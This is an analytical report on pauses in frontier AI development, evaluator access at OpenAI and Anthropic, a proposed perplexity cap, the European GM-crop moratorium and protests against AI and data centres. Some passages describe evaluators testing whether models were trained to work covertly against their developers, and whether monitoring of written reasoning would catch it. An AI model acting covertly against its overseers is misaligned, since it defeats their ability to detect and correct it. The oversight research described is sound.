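Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that AI has large benefits. He believes that careful companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes this or how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer, since that would remove the concern about authoritarian states.

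Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts that the first two would constrain companies. Companies already test their models, and a determined company could write a risk report that satisfies the rules while concealing the problem. He notes that Anthropic wrote one document to comply with California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. He worries that companies will prepare one account for the regulator and another for themselves.

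### What embedded evaluators can see

An evaluator with an employee's access could answer many questions that company announcements leave open, such as whether a paused run has stayed paused. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access to new Claude models since mid-October, with privileges similar to employees'. OpenAI's arrangement, signed with four organisations on 16 November, is easier to compare with the promise because more of its terms are public.

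Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems, has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date and can set its own priorities. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. The assessors get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished models.

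The assessors see a lot more than outside testers usually do, but less than Altman promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who says that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read staff messages on Slack. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

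*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Apollo's terms, which also limit what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which is valuable because readers will at least know where the gaps are.

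Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners. But he notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge, and he thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The restrictions matter particularly for pauses, because an assessor who can inspect one training run may learn a lot about that model without being able to tell whether the company has started another.

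### Pachocki's cap on prediction error

Even with perfect access, evaluators would need to know what companies had agreed not to exceed. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a common measure called perplexity. It describes how well a model predicts text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A developer gives the model a passage that was not in its training data and records the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens, the average error is

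L = −(1/N) Σ ln p

and perplexity is e raised to the power L. Researchers call L itself log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. A lower value means better prediction.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives figures from OpenAI's tests on part of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which, with natural logarithms, correspond to a typical probability of 37 and 40 per cent for the correct token. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems that the company had been setting them at about 0.76, or 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further important capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50 per cent. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) stresses that he does not know what those capabilities would be and that this range is an extrapolation, not the cap he wants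 companies to adopt.

Pachocki's proposal works like a conditional pause pledge in which every developer would share the same condition. Companies would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. According to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), Pachocki thinks AI could help make fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, and capabilities might then advance faster than the methods for monitoring them. Altman backed the idea, but no other developer has publicly agreed to a numerical limit.

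Earlier proposals often limited compute, but a compute cap doesn't account for better methods, which can produce a stronger model from the same compute. Perplexity would reflect that improvement if it came from pretraining.

However, Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scores about the same on OpenAI's own graph as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. Between those two releases, OpenAI's models became far more useful through further training and longer reasoning, which perplexity does not capture. A cap set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. This seems to be the most serious weakness of such a cap, and it is why Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

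The same score can also mean different things at different companies, because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of data. Companies could use a common test set and measure error per character instead of per token, but someone independent would have to keep the test secret so that developers couldn't train on it. Someone would also have to choose a level for the cap, and nobody predicted which capabilities would arrive at which score.

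### Did progress slow?

The best outside evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

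METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounted for much of it. AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by themselves, but Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". METR found no convincing evidence that shortages of compute, data or ideas would hold back progress over the next 12 months. It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration.

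METR's estimate is rough, ranging from a 30 per cent speed-up to a tripling, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*. Anthropic did not let METR assess how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public has to take METR's judgement largely on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. The second reason is fair, but the split of computing power is only a proportion, and it is hard to see how knowing it would help a competitor much.

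The assessment ended before November, so it does not measure the effect of the pretraining delay. Anthropic did not stop completely, but even a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still do nearly 1.8 times as much work as the year before if it worked at twice the previous year's pace for the rest of the year.

Elsewhere there was little sign of slowing. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four frontier models in Google's Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2. Kahn reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, which many considered the greatest unsolved problem in mathematics. OpenAI's perplexity figures improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and improved further in the next internal model.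 Pachocki attributes OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. METR studied a different company, so both explanations may be right.

### Marketing, regulatory capture and cost

Amodei's second essay came 11 days after Anthropic went public in a share sale that raised 81.3 billion dollars. Tech Trenches repeats the sceptics' charge that such warnings are a sales technique. In support, it notes that investors had read about the delay as a business risk before the public heard it described as an act of responsibility. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the essay, but a stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

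The timing does suggest that Anthropic knew how to present the delay, but it doesn't show that the company gave up nothing. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from work on capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. It set up restricted computing clusters and fixed over 18,000 internal security issues. Some of this would have been good business anyway, because stolen weights are very valuable to a competitor. The clearest sacrifice is time. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches itself mentions a larger sacrifice. Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, probably giving up much of its several-month lead.

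A different charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says that regulating laboratories with "armies of lawyers" lets incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. He adds that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who would control it. Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. A speed limit could also help whichever company is ahead when it begins by making it harder for rivals to catch up.

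Parts of the proposal fit poorly with the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company trying to capture its regulator would be more likely to ask for a single weak federal law and protection from lawsuits. The waiting period would also affect frontier developers first, including Anthropic. So his proposal looks partly self-interested, but it would restrict his own company more than capture would require.

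Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to safety experts, the CEO's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further than the plan and want to ban superintelligence outright. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours of the essay by proposing a softer measure, flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people.

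### The pauses against the five questions

OpenAI stopped some kinds of training and one release. Anthropic stopped certain tests and training environments, then postponed one pretraining run. Neither gave up a capability it wanted, and research continued in some form during most of the pauses. OpenAI's September halt came closest to a general stop because it covered internal use of frontier models as well as reinforcement learning.

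That halt lasted 11 days, and most of the others lasted weeks. The companies used the time mainly to repair software and improve monitoring. The pauses were too short to solve the harder problem of telling whether a highly capable model is hiding its intentions.

Google was the most visible holdout in the autumn, as it kept releasing frontier models while its two main rivals spoke of slowing down. Amodei estimates that Chinese developers are at most six to 12 months behind the American frontier. If he is right, American developers would lose only part of their lead by pausing for a few weeks, but could lose all of it by pausing unilaterally for a year. A single fast developer also matters more than a single careless chemical plant did, because other developers treat its progress as a reason to resume.

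OpenAI's pauses would probably have happened without any safety framework, because the incidents were reason enough to stop. Public pressure also contributed, and in the week of the evaluator agreements California sued OpenAI over what it called a loss of control. No incident prompted Anthropic's pretraining delay, and Google saw no need for a similar delay, so Anthropic's own concern about safety probably contributed, along with its interest in protecting valuable weights.

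The written pledges held up badly under commercial pressure. Anthropic removed its unconditional promise when competition made it costly, and OpenAI's framework had allowed for competitive pressure since 2025. The companies' conduct was somewhat better than their policies. Anthropic postponed its next model around the time of the largest share sale in history, and OpenAI withheld a finished product even though the delay stood to benefit its rivals. But OpenAI had a replacement on sale within two months, and Anthropic kept selling new models while the next one was on hold. Each company could also end its pause whenever it judged the work sufficient.

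## The European campaign against genetically modified crops

Campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops had no say over what biotechnology companies developed, so they put pressure on the supermarkets that bought the ingredients and the governments that had to approve the seeds. By the summer of 1999, most large British food companies were removing GM ingredients from their products, and the European Union (EU) had stopped approving new GM crops. They did so even though the technology was already on sale, profitable and supported by the US government.

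### Crops that arrived unlabelled

Scientists make a GM crop by altering its DNA directly, often by inserting a gene from another species. American farmers began planting GM varieties widely in 1996. Many of these were soya that could survive a common weedkiller, or maize and cotton that produced their own insecticide. They saved farmers money or effort but offered shoppers no obvious benefit. Mohorčich (2018) reports in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us about the Adoption* that the area planted with GM crops worldwide grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 39.9 million in 1999.

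European officials at first welcomed the technology. Parts of the European Commission, the EU's executive, had promoted biotechnology since the early 1980s, as Tiberghien and Papic point out, and the EU began authorising GM crops in 1996. British shoppers also seemed receptive. That year supermarkets sold purée made from GM tomatoes in clearly labelled cans, about 18 per cent cheaper by weight than ordinary purée, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*. It outsold every competitor over the summer.

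American soya caused more trouble because exporters did not separate GM beans from conventional ones. Soya goes into bread, biscuits, soup and confectionery, so shoppers could not easily avoid it. Marketing Week's *Supermarkets ban US soya beans in own-label products* reported in August 1996 that Tesco, Sainsbury's and other retailers were telling suppliers of their own-label products to avoid American soya. The retailers objected to the lack of labelling, and their trade association said it was "not against biotechnology".

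### Food scares, direct action and the press

In March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Ministers had spent years insisting that beef was safe. The crisis made official assurances about any new food harder to believe, even though BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification.

Stephan (2012), in *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs*, argues that the scares sped up opposition that already existed. He cites earlier surveys in which a sizeable majority of Europeans considered agricultural biotechnology harmful. This fits Austria, where 69 per cent opposed GM food in 1996, better than Britain, where 33 per cent did. By 1999 opposition had risen to 53 per cent in Britain, from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece, but only from 22 to 25 per cent in the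 Netherlands.

Greenpeace activists obstructed some of the first GM soya cargoes at European ports in late 1996. In January 1998 members of a French small farmers' union, including José Bové, spoiled a stock of GM maize seed belonging to the Swiss company Novartis, then used their trial to publicise their cause. Such actions involved few people and did little damage compared with the publicity they received. Greenpeace's best-known action in Britain, cutting down a field of GM maize in Norfolk, came in July 1999, after the supermarkets and ministers had acted.

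Newspapers gave the campaign a much larger audience. In August 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted rats' growth and weakened their immune systems. Nobody was selling these potatoes, and the Royal Society later judged his study flawed, but by February 1999 "Frankenstein food" was front-page news. According to Mohorčich, George Gaskell found that attitudes worsened more where press coverage had grown more, even though European coverage was not consistently more negative than American coverage. This correlation doesn't prove that coverage changed attitudes, because editors also cover what already worries their readers.

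### Eight weeks in the supermarkets

Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, banned GM ingredients from its own-label range in May 1998. The larger chains followed the next spring. Marks & Spencer announced on 16 March 1999 that it would withdraw GM ingredients, and Sainsbury's did the same a day later. The main practical obstacle was finding non-GM ingredients, and Farmers Weekly's *Sainsburys pledges GM-free food* (1999) reported that the two had joined Carrefour of France, Migros of Switzerland and others in a consortium to help with this.

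The next day The Independent's *Tesco isolated over policy on GM foods* reported that Tesco was the only big chain with no plans to phase out GM ingredients. The government's senior adviser on GM foods, Janet Bainbridge, had just told MPs that the public needed such foods and a moratorium would achieve nothing. Within six weeks Tesco agreed to work with Greenpeace to look for GM-free suppliers. Unilever, Nestlé and Cadbury made similar announcements within days, and Northern Foods, which supplied all the major supermarkets, did so by 7 May.

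The retailers had only modest evidence of consumer demand. Farmers Weekly's *Food giants join GM ban* (1999) reported that one in four customers in a Tesco survey wanted GM products removed. Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers demanded the change but, when asked how many, said it was a rather small percentage. Even fewer customers positively wanted GM food, so a supermarket could lose some shoppers by keeping the ingredients but hardly any by dropping them. Dropping them was also cheap, since modified soya and maize went into just over 150 of Tesco's 20,000 own-label products, according to The Independent.

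Most supermarkets' promises covered only their own brands, and Nestlé said that highly refined GM ingredients would remain in some products for a while. But the effect spread up the supply chain. Mohorčich describes farmers outside the EU who avoided GM seed because European buyers might refuse the harvest, and says this led seed companies to cut back development.

### A moratorium nobody could call a moratorium

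Under the EU's 1990 directive on GM organisms, a company applied to one country's authority, and the other member states could object or ask for more data. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth identified the most cautious governments, including Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg, and gave their officials scientific papers and introductions to sympathetic scientists. In 1998 the volume of questions brought the system to a halt. The companies made this easier by submitting applications that one activist called "really quite sketchy". BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) dates the last approval of a GM crop to April 1998.

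Environment ministers met in Luxembourg on 24 and 25 June 1999 to revise the directive. France wanted a formal moratorium, but the ministers' legal service advised that they could not suspend the existing law, according to Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament. The ministers found a way round this by making two political declarations, which appear in Europaudvalget's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), a document of the Danish parliament's European affairs committee:

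- Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg said they would take steps to have new authorisations suspended until there were rules on labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain.
- Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden said they would authorise nothing until someone had demonstrated that it had no adverse effect on health or the environment.

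Only Britain, Ireland and Portugal joined neither group. The first five countries had 30 of the 87 votes in the Council, where 26 were enough to block a decision, so they could stop approvals without changing the law. Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999) reported that the German minister, Jürgen Trittin, admitted that this was a "de facto moratorium" but that ministers could not legally call it one. Products already approved could stay on the market.

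The EU could meet the condition in the first declaration by passing laws, and it adopted a stricter directive in 2001 and rules on labelling and traceability in 2003. It resumed approvals in May 2004 with a GM sweetcorn for import. No company could ever meet the condition in the second declaration, taken literally, because no study can rule out every possible harm.

### The trade ruling and the right to opt out

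The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. According to a summary by the WTO (2006), the panel that heard the case found that the EU had operated a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, when the panel was set up. The EU had categorically denied having a moratorium. The panel also found undue delay in the handling of 24 of the 27 products at issue and ruled that national bans on approved products lacked proper risk assessments.

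Stephan says the Europeans lost on all the major issues, but the panel rejected several of the complainants' other claims and did not decide whether GM food was safe. The EU therefore had to reach decisions faster but did not have to approve anything. The Commission had already tried to get national bans lifted, but ministers upheld them in June 2005 (Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the European Union, *Environment Council*, 2005). In 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate, but it later suspended its request.

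In 2015 the EU gave its member states the right to opt out of growing GM crops. A government can now forbid farmers to plant an EU-approved crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects. It no longer has to present a political objection as a scientific claim that the crop is dangerous. Nineteen of the 28 member states used this right that year for all or part of their territory. The law does not let them ban imports.

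### Protesters, retailers, governments and farmers

Approvals stopped in April 1998, before any major supermarket had withdrawn GM ingredients, so retailers cannot have caused the initial halt. Sceptical governments caused it, with technical help from campaigners. Supermarkets withdrew GM ingredients in the spring of 1999, before the ministers' declarations and without any law requiring it. Governments were decisive in stopping planting and retailers in removing GM ingredients from food, and each made the other's decision easier to defend.

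Protest contributed to both decisions, though how much is hard to measure. Harrison (2023) estimates in *Efficacy of AI Activism* that protest made the moratorium 30 to 50 percentage points more likely. Austria would probably have resisted the crops anyway. The campaign made more difference in France and Britain, whose governments had supported the technology and changed position after public opposition grew.

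The structure of the food industry also made retailers unusually good targets, and Schurman, in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, considers that structure a primary reason for the movement's success. A few large supermarket chains dominated European food retailing and competed partly on perceived quality. They were powerful enough to change what suppliers delivered, but each feared losing customers to the others. They could also buy non-GM ingredients elsewhere, so they did not depend on Monsanto.

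Some economists attribute the strict rules to European farmers, who wanted protection from cheap imports, and European chemical companies, which wanted to keep selling conventional pesticides. Stephan finds little evidence that either group pushed for the rules. Few mainstream farming organisations opposed GM crops at first, and most farmers turned against them only after consumers did. European biotechnology companies sold products similar to those of their American rivals and lost their home market. But neither farmers nor large companies needed GM crops to survive in the short term, which probably weakened their resistance to the campaign.

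### Why American campaigners achieved less

American activists had worked with European ones since the 1980s, yet by 2006 almost 90 per cent of American soya was genetically modified. The American activists faced a different system of government, in which federal agencies approved new crops and individual states had little influence over them. In Europe, a few sceptical governments could block a decision. American regulators also judged mainly the finished product, while EU law required extra scrutiny of anything made by genetic engineering.

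Food retailing was less concentrated in the United States, and most GM soya and maize reached people indirectly as oil, syrup or animal feed. The campaign did better against foods sold under famous brands. Frito-Lay, Gerber and Heinz dropped GM ingredients in 1999, and GM potatoes disappeared from the market after restaurant chains and caterers worried about using them in french fries. Activists also helped keep a weedkiller-tolerant wheat off the market. These victories suggest the European method could work in America where the buyers were similar to those in Europe.

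Stephan gives more weight to culture. Europeans often objected to GM food on moral grounds or as an attack on traditional farming, while Americans mostly weighed its practical benefits and risks. That may help explain why Americans raised no lasting outcry in 2000 when GM maize approved only for animals turned up in taco shells. But culture cannot easily explain why British shoppers bought GM tomato purée in 1996 and supermarkets dropped it three years later. Culture probably made Europeans more receptive to the campaign, but their objections led to decisions because of the votes in the Council and the supermarkets' position.

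### Safety and the costs of refusal

The campaigners were largely wrong about the danger of eating approved GM crops. A 2010 Commission review, which Stephan cites, concluded that GM organisms are "not per se more risky" than conventionally bred plants. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on the market posed a greater risk to human health than conventional ones. European governments had similar advice at the time. Mann (1999) reported that the EU's top scientific committee had found no new evidence to support Austria's ban on two types of GM maize.

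This consensus does not settle every complaint. Weeds have evolved resistance to the weedkiller used on GM crops, and patents give seed companies power over farmers. Whether a society should accept that power is a political question. Stephan notes that ordinary Europeans in focus groups talked more about morality than risk, and that risk became central partly because regulators were used to discussing it. But campaigners also told people that the food might harm them, and later evidence has given that claim little support. The campaign shows that activists can stop a technology without being right about its risks.

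There is no agreed figure for what the refusal cost. American officials put lost maize exports to the EU at about 300 million dollars a year. European companies closed or moved some of their research, and in 2012 the German firm BASF transferred its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina. In the most serious allegation, the United States told the WTO panel that the moratorium had contributed to some developing countries' decisions to restrict GM trade and research, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The EU replied that it was defending its right to assess products carefully. In 2002 Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a severe shortage, citing fears for health and for its exports. European attitudes probably contributed to such decisions, but the governments also had their own reasons.

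### New rules for gene editing

Newer techniques let scientists change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, often without adding a foreign gene. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the old GM rules covered these plants too. The Commission proposed lighter rules in 2023, and the European Parliament adopted them on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, as Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026) reports.

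The regulation divides plants made with "new genomic techniques" into two categories. NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding. Once officials verify this, the plants are exempt from the GM rules, although seed bags must carry a label. NGT-2 plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment and authorisation. Countries can also forbid farmers to grow them, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. Organic farmers may use neither kind. The law took effect on 16 July 2026, but most of it applies only from 17 July 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, the old rules still cover gene-edited plants.

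This is a substantial retreat from treating the technique itself as suspect, but plants with foreign genes, such as the crops of the 1990s, remain under the old rules. Parliament also insisted that no plant engineered to tolerate weedkiller or produce insecticide could qualify as NGT-1, even if its genetic change was small. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *UPDATE ON GENE EDITING IN AGRICULTURE IN THE EU*, criticise such exclusions and note that gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no equivalent route to market.

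Farming and food industry groups backed the reform, which is evidence against the idea that European agriculture simply wants protection from biotechnology. Organic groups opposed it, mainly because of patents. The movement against genetically modified crops had won one of its first victories on that issue in 1995, when Parliament rejected a directive on patenting biotechnology. Parliament passed a modified version two years later, and in 2026 it rejected amendments that would have curbed patents on seeds.

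### How much Europe contained

Europe nearly stopped growing GM crops and removed most GM ingredients from supermarket food. Research continued, as did the use of GM microbes to make medicines such as insulin. Europe also kept importing tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year, mostly GM, to feed its livestock.

The freeze on approvals lasted from 1998 to 2004, but its effects on farming have lasted much longer. Only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, remains legal to plant in the EU, and Spain grows most of it. The EU approved a GM potato for industrial starch in 2010, but its maker withdrew it, and a court annulled the approval in 2013.

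The main holdouts were the United States, Brazil, Argentina and Canada, which together planted about 85 per cent of the world's GM crops by 2016. Their planting did not undo Europe's restraint, because each government could control planting on its own territory. Such control would be much less useful against a technology whose dangers could cross borders.

Without the campaign, Europe would probably still have adopted labelling rules, since retailers asked for them in 1996, and a few countries would probably have banned cultivation. A continent-wide freeze seems much less likely. The restraint survived a trade ruling and years of pressure from the Commission, but it cost most Europeans little, because shoppers and farmers could buy other food and seed. Giving up genetically modified animal feed would have been expensive because livestock farmers depended on imported soya, and Europe kept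 importing it.

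## Protest against AI and opposition to data centres

Protest groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI want companies to stop training more powerful models, mostly because they fear that people will lose control of AI. Their largest marches have drawn a few hundred people, and no company has stopped a training run at their request. Residents' groups, most of them in the United States, oppose individual data centres because of their noise and use of electricity, water and land. They have stopped dozens of projects, though few of their members set out to slow AI.

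AI research has no gatekeepers, which explains much of the difference between protest against AI and opposition to data centres. A company can't open a data centre without land, planning permission and electricity, so residents can put pressure on county boards and state governors, much as campaigners against genetically modified crops put pressure on supermarkets and ministers.

### The campaign for a pause

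PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and campaigns to pause the training of frontier models. Stop AI, from the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban and uses civil disobedience, such as blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. rf-news' *San Francisco* mentions arrests and criminal charges after earlier protests there.

A newer group, Stop the AI Race, makes a more modest demand. Its leader is Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. He wants the head of every major AI company to promise to pause frontier development if every other major developer in the world credibly does the same. A chief executive could make that promise and keep developing for now, because it takes effect only when every rival stops too. But nobody can yet verify a worldwide halt, so it would be hard to establish that the other pauses were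 credible. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when a journalist asked him about a collective pause, but the companies had not responded directly to the group's demand.

Crowds at protests against AI are small but growing. *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) reported protests in 13 countries in May 2024, but a PauseAI protest in London the following summer drew only a few dozen people. In February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Pull the Plug, which helped to organise the march, counted 500 over the whole day. Estimates for a march in San Francisco on 11 July range from just over 200 to about 400. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand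 pause on advanced AI* reported that hundreds more marched in London later in the year.

These marches brought together people who feared extinction and people who objected to job losses, rising rents or bad AI art. Pull the Plug tries to unite them by asking for legally binding citizens' assemblies on how companies should develop AI. A broad coalition can attract more people, but its members may want different things. A law protecting artists, for example, would not address the risk of losing control of AI.

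The organisers march to company offices, but they also want governments to act. Trazzi's group is calling for an international agreement that would include China and pause the training of more capable models, while leaving existing ones in use. One marcher, the AI researcher Aleesa Carbo, said demonstrations alone might not be enough but could prompt people to contact their elected representatives, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. PauseAI has also lobbied politicians. In August 2025 it published a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing a model without adequate safety information.

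The protest movement has been short of money. In 2023 Charlie Harrison, who had taken part in AI protests, thought Britain had no full-time organisers. PauseAI now has a chief executive and a British director. Harrison also considered the lack of powerful political allies a main reason for pessimism. The movement has since gained allies in Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, who called for a ban on superintelligence, but the Hugging Face hack and warnings from AI companies' own staff probably did more than the marches to win their support.

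### Residents and their county boards

A data centre for training frontier models can use as much electricity as a city. Neighbours worry that their bills will rise, that cooling will drain local water supplies, and that fans and generators will keep them awake. In Memphis, Tennessee, Black-led community groups challenged the air pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility and the lack of public oversight. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the national opposition to that dispute.

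Developers added to the opposition by being secretive. They often used a code name to hide the customer's identity and asked officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, so residents might first hear of a project when it appeared on a council agenda. Amazon, Microsoft and Google say they no longer require officials to sign these agreements, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI data centers turn politically toxic as tech giants court skeptical communities* (2026).

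Opponents of data centres won a notable local victory in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more than 200 data centre buildings. Amazon paid 427 million dollars for a former university campus, about four times its assessed value, and applied in July 2026 to build four data centres there. Residents objected, and county officials questioned whether the law allowed the project, even though data centres supply about 39 per cent of the county's budget. In October Amazon promised never to build data centres on the site. Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026) reports that the company also agreed to give the county 25 acres and 5 million dollars for housing.

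In Saline, Michigan, construction of a 16-billion-dollar data centre began weeks after residents voted against it, Fortune (2026) reports. Developers have started suing over blocked projects, sometimes successfully, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026).

### How many projects have residents stopped?

The estimates differ because researchers count different things. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts delays as well as cancellations. It attributes at least 75 of them, affecting projects worth about 130 billion dollars, to local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Fortune gives 48 projects and 156 billion dollars for all of 2025.

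Heatmap Pro, a data service, counts only cancellations. It found 25 in 2025, up from six in 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports Heatmap's estimate that developers cancelled at least 260 billion dollars of investment in the first nine months of 2026 after sustained local opposition, about half of it in the third quarter. Heatmap considers this total an undercount because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment.

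Johnson (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* that another firm, Relae, counted only 16 projects stopped in the third quarter. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, values the investment halted that quarter at 64 billion dollars, half of Heatmap's figure. The total is therefore uncertain by a factor of about two, though both Relae and Heatmap found a sharp rise.

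### Local votes and state moratoria

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring public hearings for large industrial projects.

Many of the measures still allow some data centres to be built. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio towns that banned only data centres using more than 25 megawatts, and five that banned all data centres. Some measures elsewhere last 180 days. *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (The New Republic, 2026) describes a Kansas measure that lasts ten years but applies to facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. State law also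 often protects developers who already have planning approval.

More than 500 counties and municipalities restricted or banned data centres in 2026, according to ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026). Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria early in the year, and Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state to adopt a ban. Heatmap's researchers later noted state-level moratoria in New York and Texas.

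### The Texas pause

At the start of August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told regulators and ERCOT, which runs the state's main power grid, to stop approving grid connections for data centres until they had audited every one in the queue (Webb, 2026, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*). Abbott had previously courted the industry. The queue for large new connections had reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times the most power the grid had ever supplied at once.

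Much of that queue was hypothetical. Developers file requests in several places before choosing a site, and the chairman of the state's utility commission had said in June that a lot of the demand would never come. The pause therefore stopped far less construction than was in the queue.

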